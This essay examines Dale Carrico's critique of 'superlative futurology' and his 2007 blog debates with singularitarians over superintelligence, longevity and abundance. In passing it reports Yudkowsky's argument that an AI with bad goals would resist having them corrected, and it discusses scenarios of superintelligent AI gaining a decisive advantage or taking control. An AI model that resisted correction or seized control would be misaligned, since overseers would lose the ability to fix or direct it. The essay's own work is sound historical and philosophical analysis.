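# Dale Carrico's critique of "superlative futurology" and singularitarianism

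## Dale Carrico, his blog and the people he argued with

Dale Carrico is a writer and teacher of rhetoric who spent more than a decade criticising transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to extend human lifespan and abilities far beyond present limits. He published most of this criticism on his blog, Amor Mundi. He was most critical of singularitarians, who expect machines more intelligent than humans to bring on a period of radical change, called the Singularity, and who think somebody should prepare for it or steer it. Carrico argued that transhumanists and singularitarians had restated formerly religious hopes as forecasts about technology. He called this way of talking "superlative futurology" or "superlativity". In his sense, a forecast was superlative if it went beyond predicting big changes, gave future technology a religious kind of significance and promised an escape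 from human limits.

The argument was most heated in the autumn of 2007, when it involved a few small organisations and a number of blogs. Carrico's opponents included Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The worry that a badly designed superhuman AI could ruin humanity has since spread from those blogs to governments and the largest AI companies, which makes the old argument more interesting than it would otherwise be.

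### A critic from close by

In *Thinking What We Are Doing* (2017), an extract from a dossier he had to write for the San Francisco Art Institute, Carrico described himself as trained in rhetoric and teaching critical theory to art students. Critical theory, as he taught it, starts from Marx, Nietzsche and Freud and looks for the interests and desires behind ideas and institutions. He put the difference between literal and figurative language at the centre of the subject, and held that figures of speech help to make the social world. This training shows in nearly everything he wrote about futurists. He usually asks what kind of language a forecast is and what it does for the people who repeat it, well before he asks whether it will come true. His opponents mostly wanted to ask first whether it would come true, and this difference explains much of the exasperation on both sides.

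He also taught in the Department of Rhetoric at the University of California, Berkeley. His teaching dealt with technology early on. The reading list that Carrico (2005) posted for a critical theory course, "Critique, Subjection, Prostheses", opened with Donna Haraway's manifesto for cyborgs. Twelve years later he taught a summer course at Berkeley on digital networks and democracy. Students watched *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, a film about a defence computer that takes control of the world, and then read the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge on the Singularity. In the course description, Carrico asked whether talk of AI helps to excuse unaccountable algorithms and confuses thinking about autonomous weapons, and he set aside whether AI is logically possible or technically plausible.

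Carrico named the political thinker Hannah Arendt as his largest influence, and he took his blog's name, "love of the world", from her personal motto. From her he also took the view that politics is something many different people do together in a shared world, with an outcome none of them can know or settle in advance. Someone who holds that view will dislike anyone who claims to foresee the outcome. Carrico used "futurity" for the openness of what people may yet decide together, and "The Future", in capitals and scare quotes, for a single endpoint that someone claims to see coming.

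Carrico did not oppose technology itself. He supported public funding for research, wide access to new medical treatments for those who freely choose them, and a basic income. For several years he also worked alongside the people he criticized. He was a fellow of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank that the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the sociologist James Hughes founded in 2004. He held the position from the institute's first year until 2008, according to the IEET's note under *A Superlative Schema of Critiques of Transcendentalized Technology* (2007), one of several attacks on transhumanist thinking that it reprinted from his blog. He considered Hughes, a transhumanist, a friend.

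Carrico knew the material, and at least one opponent said so. In *A Non-Superlative Disagreement on Human Finitude*, the transhumanist Lincoln Cannon (2008) called him better acquainted with transhumanism than any other antagonist he knew of. Cannon had no reason to flatter Carrico, though he had only recently started reading the blog. Carrico's posts were less courteous than Cannon's reply. He called his opponents a "Robot Cult" and their hoped-for AI a "Robot God", and in one post he warned readers that they would have to get through some snark to reach the argument.

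### The texts and their dates

In the October 2007 schema, Carrico called "Transformation Not Transcendence" his first piece against what he then called "Superlative Technology Discourse". He said he had written it a few years earlier, so it probably dates from 2004 or 2005. In *You Need A Singularity Like You Need A Black Hole In Your Head* (2014), he linked to "The Singularity Won't Save Your Ass" as an early critique but didn't give its year.

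Most of the argument appeared in September and October 2007. The schema is dated October 27 at the IEET. On the 28th Carrico answered a blogger called Roko, who had accused him of wanting to ban imagination. On the 29th he published "Debating Singularitarians", which he built from the previous day's comment thread. *Why Pay Attention to Marginal Techno Discourses?* (2007), published on the 31st, explained why he spent so much effort on groups he considered marginal. He thought they stated, in undiluted form, assumptions that ran through respectable talk about technology, and he compared the exercise to reading Ayn Rand to understand free-market politics. He gathered that autumn's pieces, with later additions, under the heading "The Superlative Summary".

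Two years later he condensed his case into an essay for the online journal Re-public. The same year he began collecting his one-liners, which he called "Futurological Brickbats". *Top Posts for 2012* (2012), his own selection from that year, lists eleven posts, most of them aimed at futurists, including "An Open Letter to the Robot Cultists".

The most orderly version is a journal article. Carrico posted its abstract in *Existenz Abstracts on the Transhumanoids* (2013) on 27 September of that year, for an issue that grew out of a panel of the Karl Jaspers Society of North America in San Francisco. Carrico (2013), in *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains*, belongs to the Fall 2013 issue of *Existenz*, although the journal first put it online on 4 March 2014. He built it on seven distinctions, for which he claimed no particular originality:

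- actual technologies, each with its own users and costs, against "technology" as one general force;
- progress towards an end that people have openly chosen, against progress as destiny;
- mainstream futurology, the forecasting and promotion done by think tanks, companies and the technology press, against the superlative kind;
- superlativity against "supernativity", his word for the opposite camp, which wants to protect a supposedly natural humanity from technology;
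- posthumanism as a criticism of humanist philosophy, against transhumanism;
- futurist ideas, against the subcultures of people who identify with them;
- futurity against "The Future".

Carrico's critique covers both ideas and subcultures. He used to call the latter "sub(cult)ural futurism", bracketing "cult" to show what he thought of groups held together by identifying with one particular imagined future. Criticizing such a group is different from criticizing a forecast that its members happen to share.

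After *Existenz*, he wrote more in fragments, many of them Twitter threads that he copied to the blog. In January 2016, just after the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky died, Carrico (2016) complained that Minsky had substituted a calculating, machine-like understanding for the intelligence of living beings. That April, Carrico (2016) predicted that AI would bring neither a singularity nor a "robocalypse". In July, Carrico (2016) defended his aphorism that every futurism is a retro-futurism, arguing that such visions hide reactionary politics behind a progressive look. He also wrote on the subject for the website of the literary journal *boundary 2*, observing in *Artificial Intelligence as Alien Intelligence* that science fiction was so preoccupied with intelligence that it was bound to keep returning to artificial and alien minds.

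He was still posting in June 2017. Every dated text in this chronology therefore predates the language models that became widely used from late 2022, and none of these texts shows what he thinks of those systems.

Quotations from Carrico's blog are hard to date because he went back and revised posts. The *Futurological Brickbats Anthology* is dated 27 July 2009, but he describes its contents as "arranged and updated", so any given line may have been written or changed later. His vocabulary also changed. In 2007 the three great technological hopes were superintelligence, superlongevity and superabundance; by 2013 the second was "supercapacitation", a wider term. The copies at the IEET are a safer source for what he said in the autumn of 2007.

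### What his opponents believed in 2007

Transhumanism was small and divided. The World Transhumanist Association had almost 5,000 members in 2007, up from 2,000 seven years earlier. Ferrando (2013), in *Posthumanism, Transhumanism, Antihumanism, Metahumanism, and New Materialisms*, lists extropian, liberal and democratic variants. The extropians of the 1990s leaned strongly towards free markets, while Hughes and his allies wanted a welfare state that would distribute the new technologies fairly. A person could also be a transhumanist without believing in the Singularity. The blog post *waiting for our post-singularity robot overlords* (2011) attributes the confusion between the two ideas to Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and author, who embraced both with equal enthusiasm and was the person reporters turned to about both.

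"The Singularity" had no single meaning. Yudkowsky (2007) sorted the discussion into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one. MIRI (2007) dates his post to 30 September, a few weeks before the exchanges on Amor Mundi peaked. The forum essay *Which singularity schools plus the no singularity school was right?* reprints the claims in full.

Kurzweil's school, *Accelerating Change*, holds that new technology speeds up further progress, so people are wrong to expect about as much change in the future as they have seen in their own lives. Its strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so a forecaster can say fairly precisely when AI will arrive.

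Yudkowsky credited the *Event Horizon* view to Vinge. In this view, human brains have produced all progress so far, and the future becomes different in kind once technology improves on those brains. In the strong version, the future becomes absolutely unpredictable, because predicting what a superhuman mind will do would take a mind at least as good. For example, nobody can say where the chess computer Deep Blue will move without playing chess at Deep Blue's level.

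The idea of an *Intelligence Explosion* goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, and Yudkowsky counted himself among its supporters. Intelligence produces technology, and if technology can in turn raise intelligence, each gain helps to produce the next. The strong claim depends on how many further improvements of similar size each improvement leads to on average. If that number is *k*, the whole chain adds up to 1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ and so on. The total levels off at ten if *k* is 0.9, but if *k* is above 1 it has no ceiling except the limits of physics, as in a nuclear chain reaction that has gone critical. Yudkowsky thought that self-improving AI would end up with *k* above 1.

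The strong claims do not fit together. A timetable based on a curve is hard to reconcile with absolute unpredictability, and an explosion need not follow a smooth curve. Carrico often wrote as though the Singularity were one doctrine. His denial that technology in general is accelerating directly challenged Kurzweil's school, but the feedback argument could still hold because it needs only one technology to take off.

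The Singularity Institute worked from the feedback argument. It hoped to create what it called "Friendly AI", a superintelligent AI whose goals are good for humanity. It would start from a "seed", a first program able to improve itself. The seed would have to be an AGI (artificial general intelligence), meaning an AI able to do the full range of intellectual work that people do. The goals had to be right from the start. Yudkowsky argued that a system able to rewrite itself would tend to keep the goals it already had. His example was Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not now want people to die. By the same reasoning, an AI with bad goals would resist having them corrected. Yudkowsky admitted in 2011 that he could not yet turn this argument into a formal proof.

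Michael Anissimov, a blogger who supported the Institute, stated its purpose in a comment on Amor Mundi in October 2007. He wrote that if enhancement technology produces a superintelligence, people have a duty to maximise the chance that it will care about humanity as a whole and not only about itself or some narrow group. He added that no other organisation was pursuing this in a structured way. Carrico reprinted the comment in "Debating Singularitarians" with a jeer after almost every sentence, but he also made a fair request for a definition of "Friendly Seed AGI" in a sentence or two, and another of "intelligence".

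His other two targets were Eric Drexler's molecular nanotechnology and Aubrey de Grey's anti-ageing programme. Drexler envisages molecular-scale machines that would assemble goods, and possibly copies of themselves, with atomic precision and at very low cost. De Grey regards ageing as a build-up of several kinds of damage in the body, which medicine could learn to repair repeatedly.

### The people in the argument

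Yudkowsky is mostly a target in the dispute, although Carrico mentions recent exchanges with him in October 2007. Anissimov was the most persistent defender, and Carrico, despite the mockery, introduced him as "Friend of Blog". Nick Tarleton also argued the singularitarian side against Carrico.

Giulio Prisco, an Italian transhumanist, was unusual in accepting the label, and he published an essay called "In Defense of Superlativity". Carrico replied in November in a post that the IEET also carried. Prisco expected people to be able to copy their minds into computers by the end of this century or during the next. He did not think he would live to see it, so he had signed up for cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them later. Hughes, who ran the IEET, was politically closer to Carrico than any of the others and wanted transhumanism to be a democratic movement of the left.

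A commenter who signed as "Utilitarian" gave Carrico perhaps his most careful reading. He summarized Carrico's position, as he understood it, in ten numbered points and marked the ones he accepted, including the complaint that some transhumanists had for years promised world-changing inventions too soon. Other commenters supported Carrico, chiefly Jim Fehlinger, who posted as "jimf". Fehlinger quoted at length from Bertrand Russell on fanaticism and from books about gurus, and was, if anything, harsher than Carrico.

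## The claim that superintelligence, long life and abundance replace the attributes of God

### What Carrico meant by "superlative"

Carrico worked out his definition while arguing with Anissimov, who found it odd that someone who doubted technology could cause extreme, sweeping change should identify with people who believed it could. On 7 September, Carrico (2007), in *More on Superlativity (The Exchange Continues)*, replied that he doubted no such thing and that he didn't identify with transhumanists either. He gave superlativity three parts:

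- a focus on an idealized, distant future, where he thought it more useful to look at futures growing out of present problems;
- an exaggerated, transcendent significance of the kind people once found mainly in religion, which authoritarian or cult-like groups can exploit;
- an invitation to identify personally with one future scenario instead of deliberating about it.

He thought that each part tended to support the other two. None of the three is about whether a forecast is true. When Anissimov pressed him on whether Drexler's molecular manufacturing was possible, Carrico agreed that it was logically possible and added, "So what?" He wrote that any number of other outcomes were just as possible. An anonymous commenter then reasonably asked him to criticize the predictions rather than the people who made them.

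Three weeks later, on 28 September, Carrico told Tarleton in *Still More on Superlativity* (2007) that the word meant treating technology as if it developed by itself and giving it "a kind of sublime significance". It did not mean "big changes", which hardly anyone denied. He expected this treatment of technology to lead to religious imagery, uncritical belief and contempt for the body, among other things. He also wrote that superlative outcomes "are not achievable at all", because seeking them means aiming at the transcendental, in his technical sense.

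That last claim is true by definition. If engineers could achieve an outcome, it would not be superlative in Carrico's sense, so the definition cannot settle whether any particular machine or drug is possible. Somebody would first have to show that the people hoping for it want something transcendental. Tarleton replied that he saw little superlativity, in this sense, in singularitarian writing, though he admitted that it had once sounded pathological to him too. He wrote that distrusting claims that sound religious was a good rule of thumb, but that "reality is under no obligation to always conform to it". People who treat a technology religiously may still be right that it is coming.

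### The schema

By late October Carrico had turned the comparison with religion into a table. It starts with the three attributes that theologians traditionally give to God, which he called the "omnipredicates": knowing everything, being able to do everything, and being perfectly good. Carrico matched each with a technological hope, or "superpredicate", and with an ordinary activity that he thought made the hope seem plausible. The IEET's copy preserves the 2007 wording.

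| Attribute of God | Technological hope | Ordinary activity |
|---|---|---|
| Omniscience | Superintelligence | Warranted knowledge |
| Omnipotence | Superlongevity | Consensual healthcare |
| Omnibenevolence | Superabundance | Commonwealth |

Warranted knowledge is belief that people can justify to one another. Consensual healthcare is medicine that patients choose freely and with proper information. Commonwealth is roughly the wealth and public provision that a society shares.

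Carrico's argument begins with conflicts among the attributes of God. A God who already knows everything that will happen cannot do anything different, and so cannot do everything. A God who knows about every horror, has the power to prevent it and is perfectly good ought to have prevented it. Carrico concluded that the idea of an all-knowing, all-powerful and perfectly good being is incoherent. Any "posthuman" condition would also be finite, and the people in it would still need one another.

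He then tried to explain why people would want something incoherent. He compared futurists to a child who cannot imagine an infinite God and so pictures an old man with a long beard in a stone chair. Futurists, he argued, shrink omniscience to superintelligence, which sounds like something an engineer might build, but their passion still comes from the idea of omniscience. He thought such ideas seem plausible because of ordinary work. Superlongevity, for example, sounds reasonable because medicine treats disease, and the word would have no content without actual healthcare. Carrico concluded that people gain nothing from the superlative terms, because whatever is real in them already belongs to science, medicine or public policy. In his view, the terms also bring in religious passion and distract people from political choices.

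The theological step damages the futurists' case less than it seems to. The divine attributes conflict because they are unlimited, but a machine could know and do much more than any person without contradiction. Carrico half conceded this when he wrote that no technology could deliver literally unlimited capacities. On his own account, then, futurists' forecasts have the appeal of the divine attributes without the incoherence, and a forecast is not wrong because it appeals to people. "Utilitarian" made the point well in the comments on Carrico's *Superlative Summary* (2007). He granted that singularitarians and religious believers shared some basic motives, but so do people who take homeopathic remedies and people who take antibiotics, and one has to examine the treatments to find out which works.

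The pairings are also loose. Anne Corwin, a blogger interested in longevity, objected that a very long-lived person could still be crushed by a truck and so would not be omnipotent. In the comments on the blog version, *A Superlative Schema* (2007), Carrico replied that he meant correlations, "definitely not perfect parallelisms", and that he was still tinkering with the details. The blog copy now uses the wider term "supercapacitation" in the omnipotence row, which largely meets her objection.

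Carrico also changed the ordinary activities he compares these hopes with. In 2007 he paired superintelligence with knowledge, but in the *Existenz* article he describes it as an inflated version of work on network security and user-friendly software. Whether a hope adds anything to ordinary work depends on which work it is compared with. AI research is the obvious comparison for superintelligence, but it appears in neither version.

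The schema works best for abundance. The 2013 article explains the link with perfect goodness, which is not obvious at first. Cheap energy and tiny, versatile factories are supposed to provide for everyone, so that people never have to settle who gets what. A commenter on the 7 September post described enthusiasts who proposed to cover deserts with solar panels made by nanotechnology and use the power to turn seawater into drinking water. The commenter answered that the plan would fail its first environmental review and that access to water is mainly a political and economic problem, which the plan does leave out.

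People can still gain something from thinking about distant possibilities. "Utilitarian" asked Carrico to compare saving a five-year-old with saving a fifty-year-old. If there is a substantial chance that medicine will give today's children a thousand years of healthy life but will come too late for people now in middle age, that is a reason to put more effort now into preventing deaths among children. Carrico answered that he did not oppose models or foresight, as long as they grew out of present work and allowed for the many people with a stake in the outcome. That condition is sensible, but by accepting foresight on those terms, Carrico gives up the claim that the distant forecast is useless.

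### Why an atheist objected to misplaced faith

Carrico was a cheerful atheist who had little objection to religion as such. He said that religious claims usually made sense to him once he translated them into aesthetic ones. In August 2009 he wrote that he disapproved of religiosity "only when it pretends to scientificity".

Carrico had explained the reasoning more fully in his March 2008 answer to Cannon, where he distinguished five ways a belief can be reasonable: scientific (or "efficacious"), moral, aesthetic, ethical and political (Carrico, 2008). In his view, a scientific belief has to win general agreement through evidence that others can reproduce, but people can reasonably differ over what makes life worth living. To be reasonable, a person must also know which kind of justification a belief calls for.

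Cannon, a Mormon, professed faith in a God who keeps progressing in knowledge and power. Carrico did not share this faith, but he could connect Cannon's language to Wendell Berry's writing about working the land, or Hannah Arendt's about the happiness of public life. Cannon was testifying to what mattered to him, not reporting an experimental result. Carrico thought keeping the two apart was about as easy, or as hard, as separating church and state. He also didn't mind futurism presented as poetry or fiction, and asked who needed Kurzweil when they could read *Dune*.

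A forecast that machines will outthink people is different, because the people making it expect everyone to accept it as fact. If it is really a statement of hope, they are claiming an authority they haven't earned, and they can dismiss anyone who disagrees as ignorant of science. That is a fair complaint about some futurists. But Carrico's distinction also counts against the way he argued. A claim about what machines will be able to do is factual, so by his rule people should judge it on the evidence, whatever its supporters feel about it. He usually answered that no scientific consensus had formed around such claims. In 2009 the lack of consensus was a good reason for caution, but it was far from enough to show that the claims were faith.

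### The dilemma he put to Anissimov

In 2009 Anissimov adopted Carrico's three terms on his blog, Accelerating Future, calling superlongevity, superintelligence and superabundance "a perfect summary of what we want and need". Fight Aging!'s *Superlongevity, Superintelligence, Superabundance* quotes his explanation of each at length. Superlongevity would come from finding the mechanisms of ageing and counteracting them at the molecular level faster than they cause damage. A superintelligence would be smarter than humans in every domain, and might take decades or longer to create. Superabundance would come from programmable machines that copy themselves using easily available materials. He thought all this "incredibly challenging, but seemingly inevitable" as long as civilization kept progressing, though perhaps not within his lifetime.

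Carrico denied that superintelligence, long life and abundance were goals at all. He argued that Anissimov might simply favour better healthcare, software and manufacturing, in which case almost everyone already agreed with him and nobody needed a movement to say so. Otherwise, Anissimov was using the good reputation of those activities to promote a project at odds with how people actually practise them, and had no claim to be talking about science. Carrico added that hearing that medicine will one day deliver superlongevity doesn't help a researcher treat a particular disease. He thought such talk did harm, because loose language about "playing god" had kept money from useful research.

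The dilemma is a good test of vague enthusiasm, but it fails for a specific, ambitious goal that few people are yet pursuing. "Utilitarian" had described such a goal in 2007. After adolescence, a person's yearly risk of dying rises with age, and medicine might one day stop the rise. If the risk stayed at 1 in 1,000, roughly what a young adult faces, people would live another 1,000 years on average, and half of them would die within about 700. Nobody would be immortal, and people would still die in accidents. Yet this limited medical goal, which could be checked against a table of death rates, implies the lifespans that Carrico treated as an article of faith.

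Such a goal isn't ordinary medicine in the sense the dilemma requires, since medicine can treat one disease after another without ever aiming at it. It doesn't conflict with medicine either, because researchers would pursue it with the usual experiments and trials. Anissimov made a similar argument in the comments, saying that attacking the biochemical foundations of ageing was a promising line of research even if it never extended life indefinitely, and that mainstream gerontologists failed to see this. He spoiled the point by adding that most gerontologists saw ageing as a "mystical, unstoppable force". Carrico called that "utter nonsense" and replied that medical researchers solve actual problems as they can. Carrico may well have been right about the gerontologists, but he didn't answer the research proposal.

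The same gap appears with AI. In the 28 September thread, an anonymous commenter asked which advances would justify serious work on safety, and suggested candidates such as a medical system that could plan and carry out all of a patient's treatment, including surgery. Even Fehlinger agreed that several of them would be "pretty interesting developments".

Carrico could still say that announcing a goal doesn't advance it, and that anyone who wants longer lives should fund or do the research. For many of his readers that was good advice. But advocacy can change what researchers work on. "Utilitarian" pointed to the activists who had reshaped research and regulation on HIV and cancer, and tentatively suggested that open talk of long life might do the same for ageing. Neither of them had the evidence to settle whether such talk helps or, as Carrico feared, puts funders off.

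One commenter on the 2009 post, whom Carrico addressed as Mitchell, thought that de Grey, Yudkowsky and Drexler were broadly right about what technology could do, but still called Carrico the most helpful opponent transhumanism had ever had. Mitchell summarised the critique in one line as "You cannot escape finitude, error, or politics." A person can accept this and still work to slow ageing or build a very capable machine.

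### "Godlike" or far more capable than people

In the same post, Carrico paraphrased the futurists' goals as having everything at no cost and "always being right about everything". Anissimov had written only that a superintelligence would be smarter than humans in every domain. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers likewise uses "superintelligence" to mean an intelligence far above the human level. The idea of a mind that is never wrong may well be incoherent, but a mind could coherently surpass humans at everything and still make mistakes. Carrico's argument that the hope is absurd depends on the mind being infallible, whereas singularitarians hope for one that surpasses humans.

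Many of the people Carrico criticized rejected the literal version of these ideas. "Utilitarian" agreed that literal immortality and a literal economy without scarcity were almost certainly out of reach. Fehlinger himself quoted the writer Damien Broderick telling the extropians' mailing list that nothing made of parts could be incapable of dying. "Utilitarian" also saw nothing transcendental in the rapid feedback of an intelligence explosion. The word "transcendental" doesn't help to answer the technical question of whether any such feedback would run far enough to matter.

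Still, the religious tone Carrico describes does appear in other people's writing about the future. A contributor to Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009) predicted that technology would bring humanity to "complete satisfaction with its condition". HedWeb's *Superintelligence, Superlongevity, and Superhappiness* compares a future without animal suffering to the peaceable kingdom in Isaiah, though its author calls this a dream and admits to personal pessimism. In December 2025, *The Oligarch Control Problem*, a post on the futurist blog dw2, promised a life better than the paradises of philosophers and religions. The post does not neglect politics, since most of it is about the danger that a few people will control the most advanced AI. Levin (2024), in *Transhumanism Is Dangerously Unradical*, identifies a prominent line of transhumanist argument for raising intelligence and lifespan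 so far beyond any human ceiling that the resulting beings would count as "godlike". Levin is also a critic, however, and a being that is godlike in this sense could still have limits.

Carrico's answer to the charge of using one word in two senses was that futurists disavow the unlimited hope while drawing their passion from it, so they can sincerely say "far more capable" and still long for something more. By April 2009, he was arguing that the proper question about the three hopes was why they seem so desirable and plausible to the people invested in them. That is a good question to ask about the Edge contributor, but it has a serious weakness as a general method. A denial counts as evidence of disavowal, so a careful singularitarian cannot show that the diagnosis is wrong. Even where the diagnosis is right, it explains only why someone finds a forecast attractive.

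Cannon's response differed from these because he was happy to be religious. In 2008 he had already rejected both the absolutely finite and the absolutely infinite. The next January, in *Non-Superlative Religious Ideologies*, Cannon (2009) agreed that superlativity was nonsensical and did practical harm, but denied that transhumanism depended on it. He argued that a god who is always progressing never reaches omniscience and so avoids the old contradictions, as do people who want to keep extending their abilities. He also rejected what he took to be Carrico's view, that transhumanism without superlativity would amount to universal healthcare and pro-choice politics. He saw the features that looked cult-like to Carrico as a source of strength, because myth and beauty move people who would otherwise do nothing. He was willing to bet that something like transhumanism or Mormonism would outlast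 any ideology "that expresses itself most fully in eloquent moderation".

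## The argument against singularitarian claims about AI

Carrico left AI research out of his schema and seldom wrote about it in detail. His fullest case against the singularitarians is "Debating Singularitarians", his October 2007 reply to Anissimov. Underneath the jeering, it contains an argument with five premises:

1. Singularitarians cannot define "intelligence" or "friendliness", the words their project depends on.
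2. They reach catastrophe only through a long chain of ifs.
3. They made up the "5% risk" that they use to raise money.
4. The real dangers of software are things like malware, automated weapons and surveillance, and these call for ordinary politics.
5. Only companies and armed forces could build a superintelligent machine.

Carrico concluded that talk of superintelligence adds nothing to the politics people need and makes them easier to frighten.

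### Definitions, ifs and the 5% risk

Carrico wanted to know what being "smarter" consists of, how many dimensions it has and how it depends on having a body. He also asked why those who prized intelligence took so little interest in the kind that already appears when people cooperate over digital networks. He told "Utilitarian" that he wouldn't discuss whether superintelligence was feasible, or when it might come, until its advocates knew what "intelligent" meant.

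That is too strict. People can measure how well a machine does particular jobs without agreeing on a definition, and a machine that outperformed people at every job would matter whatever anyone called it. He had a better point about friendliness, because engineers can't design a machine to bring about a good outcome if they can't say what one is. But this counts against the Institute's hope of a solution, not its worry, because a very capable machine is more dangerous if nobody can specify good goals.

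Anissimov wrote that the question about intelligence enhancement was "when", not "if". Carrico was right to object, and pointed out that a person can believe human intelligence is entirely natural and still doubt that AI will work. Anissimov also warned that things "could be grim" if a superintelligence didn't care about humanity, noting that a few thousand Europeans with somewhat better technology had enslaved millions. Carrico replied by typing "if" more than a dozen times in a row.

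The arithmetic behind the joke is sound. If a forecast needs five steps, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole forecast has about a 33% chance of coming true. At 50% a step, the chance drops to about 3%. But Carrico didn't list the steps or say how likely he thought each one was, and a small chance of a very large loss can still deserve attention. In the thread under Carrico's post of 28 September, "Utilitarian" had made the same point about medicines. If nine in ten new HIV drugs fail in trials, a new one is worth no more than a tenth of what it would be if success were certain, but it is still worth something.

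Carrico's best attack on the 5% figure is a parody from 28 October, in which a Professor Zed is making "goofog" in a jungle laboratory, and it might kill a billion people. The story is probably rubbish, but if there is even a 5% chance that it's true, a billion dollars for the institute that promises to stop Zed looks cheap. The expected loss is 50 million lives, so if the institute were completely successful, each life saved would cost $20. If donors hesitate, the institute can raise the possible death toll to five billion, and the cost per life falls to $4. This is a serious objection to any argument that multiplies a guessed probability by a number of deaths the speaker is free to choose.

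The parody leaves out any reason to believe in goofog. There was at least some reason to believe in AI, since brains are physical objects and are intelligent. Roko, whose post Carrico was answering, admitted there was a good chance that transhumanists were wrong about AGI and only wanted people to make contingency plans in case they were right. Carrico replied, "you guys really are awesome, if you do say so yourselves."

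### Malware, weapons and who could build it

Carrico agreed that software could do catastrophic harm. He argued in "Debating Singularitarians" that anyone serious about dangerous machines would campaign against secret military budgets and war profits, and for war crimes tribunals, conventions on automated weapons and international policing of malware. These proposals are sensible, and people can support them without believing in superintelligence.

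"Utilitarian" was baffled, though, by the idea that fear of superintelligence grew out of fear of malware. He pointed out that a computer virus isn't an agent, whereas the Institute was worried about a machine that pursues goals. Carrico answered that science fiction constantly connects the two fears, and that singularitarians came closest to a real problem when they touched on malware. Carrico's remedies suit a machine that somebody is misusing, but they would do much less about a machine that has the wrong goals despite its owners' good intentions.

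He also thought the Institute would never get to build its machine. If it looked close to succeeding, the authorities would shut the laboratory and jail the staff, "and a good job too". Otherwise, only "corporate-militarists" would have the resources, the will and the permission to build it.

### Moore's Law and the AI that never arrived

In 2013 Carrico wrote that many futurists treat Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years, as a guarantee that AI will appear, soon match people and then surpass them. He argued that if the assumptions of AI's advocates are as wrongheaded as they seem, Moore's Law is no more reason to expect a superintelligent AI any time soon than a growing pile of sand or abacuses would be. He thought these advocates ignored how much human intelligence is intuitive, social and bodily, and he compared the brain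 to a gland rather than a computer.

The conditional is hard to fault, because faster chips can't make a hopeless method work. But Carrico said little about whether the method is hopeless. Fehlinger had said more in the September 2007 thread, quoting the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's argument that nobody can write out everyday know-how as a set of facts and rules. Fehlinger concluded that an AI that worked by manipulating symbols would never happen. He found simulating nervous systems less implausible and left open whether computers would become fast enough for it. Dreyfus may well be right about hand-written rules, but his objection may not apply to the leading AI systems of 2026, which learn from enormous numbers of examples.

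The physicist Richard Jones, whose criticism of futurists Carrico reprinted with approval, stated the doubt more carefully. He thought AGI would need conceptual breakthroughs and that nobody could predict what they would be or when they would come. That unpredictability is a good reason to distrust a timetable, but an equally good reason not to rule out an early date.

When Marvin Minsky died in January 2016, Carrico (2016) wrote that enthusiasts had confidently predicted AI for generations and that it "has never yet arrived". This was a fair description of the past if "AI" meant a machine with general intelligence. The failed predictions show that the people making them were overconfident, but they are a weak guide to the future because the next attempt could still succeed.

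### Declining to forecast

Carrico denied that he was making a forecast. In "Debating Singularitarians" he wrote that he didn't utterly discount the 5% risk, and he didn't claim to be certain that the feared scenarios wouldn't happen. He thought the singularitarians had produced too little real science to deserve technical criticism.

Carrico didn't keep to this. James Hughes had suggested that superintelligent AI could evolve from computer viruses on the internet, and that autumn "Utilitarian" said it was far more plausible that people would build it on purpose. Carrico replied that both were so close to "zero probability" that comparing them was a waste of time. On 24 October he had told Anissimov that in twenty years "Robot Gods" would still be on the science fiction shelves, and that of Yudkowsky and Drexler, only Drexler was likely to be remembered.

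Carrico didn't strictly contradict himself, since a person can consider something almost impossible without being certain. But "close to zero" is a judgment about feasibility, which he had refused to discuss, and he gave no technical reasons for it.

### Tarleton's technical questions

Tarleton had identified the gap a month earlier, in the first comment on Carrico's post of 28 September. He asked how likely it was that a small group with modest resources could develop an AGI powerful enough to give it a significant advantage over the rest of the world. He also asked how likely superintelligence was in the next few decades, and how much difference it would make. He accepted that Carrico was rightly criticizing singularitarians at a different level, but said these questions remained whatever anyone thought of the psychology of the people asking them. If the probability was more than trivial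 and the effects would be radical, he argued, people should be giving the subject much more thought than the "nearly zero" it was getting.

Tarleton also argued, in effect, that the answers mattered to Carrico's own subject, because Carrico couldn't know how far politics would shape AI without some idea of what it takes to make one. A technology that takes the resources of a state or a huge corporation leaves a lot of room for public pressure. If a few skilled people can build it cheaply, the politics of the wider society matters less, and what matters most is who builds it first.

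Carrico replied that a debate about how many angels fit on a pinhead can seem to monks like a technical discipline, with clever participants and real insights, but an outsider can judge it without joining. He agreed with Fehlinger that nobody had demonstrated the plausibility of AGI to the intellectual world at large. His main answer, though, was that the images and assumptions of futurist talk affect how people think about technology now. He thought this influence was almost always terrible, above all for democracy, and that singularitarians drew attention away from it and towards an imaginary far future whenever they insisted on a technical debate.

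Carrico was right that a forecast can do harm long before anyone knows whether it is true, but the size of the harm depends partly on whether it is true. Money spent preparing for a danger is wasted if the danger never comes, but may be very well spent if it is real. Anyone who tries to assess the present effects of such forecasts therefore soon comes back to Tarleton's questions.

The last commenter in the thread, a physicist who had argued with the nanotechnologists for years, sided with Carrico and had come to suspect that apparently technical discussions were often proxies for "profound ideological disagreements". Many of them probably are, but a question asked for ideological reasons can still have a technical answer.

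### When to start talking about nuclear weapons

A commenter whom others in the thread later called "Utilitarian" asked Carrico and Fehlinger in what year public discussion of nuclear weapons would first have done some good, and which developments in physics and politics made it the right year. He asked much the same about biological weapons and climate change.

Carrico didn't answer. Fehlinger suggested 1939, when Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that the physicist Leo Szilard had drafted. Fehlinger thought AI was different because a fission weapon was by then a well-established technical possibility. "Utilitarian" replied that the Manhattan Project still faced massive engineering problems, with no guarantee of solving them. He argued that chain reactions had shown that a bomb might be possible, just as human brains show that intelligence is possible, though he admitted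 that far more engineering lay between a brain and an AI than between a chain reaction and a bomb.

He argued for starting early because some preparations take a long time. The superpowers set up their hotline, and strategists worked out how to secure nuclear weapons, only after the bomb existed. He thought people could have worked on such measures sooner and perhaps made the early Cold War less dangerous. Similarly, philosophers might need a long time to decide what goals an AI should have, and they could begin before anyone had a working AI.

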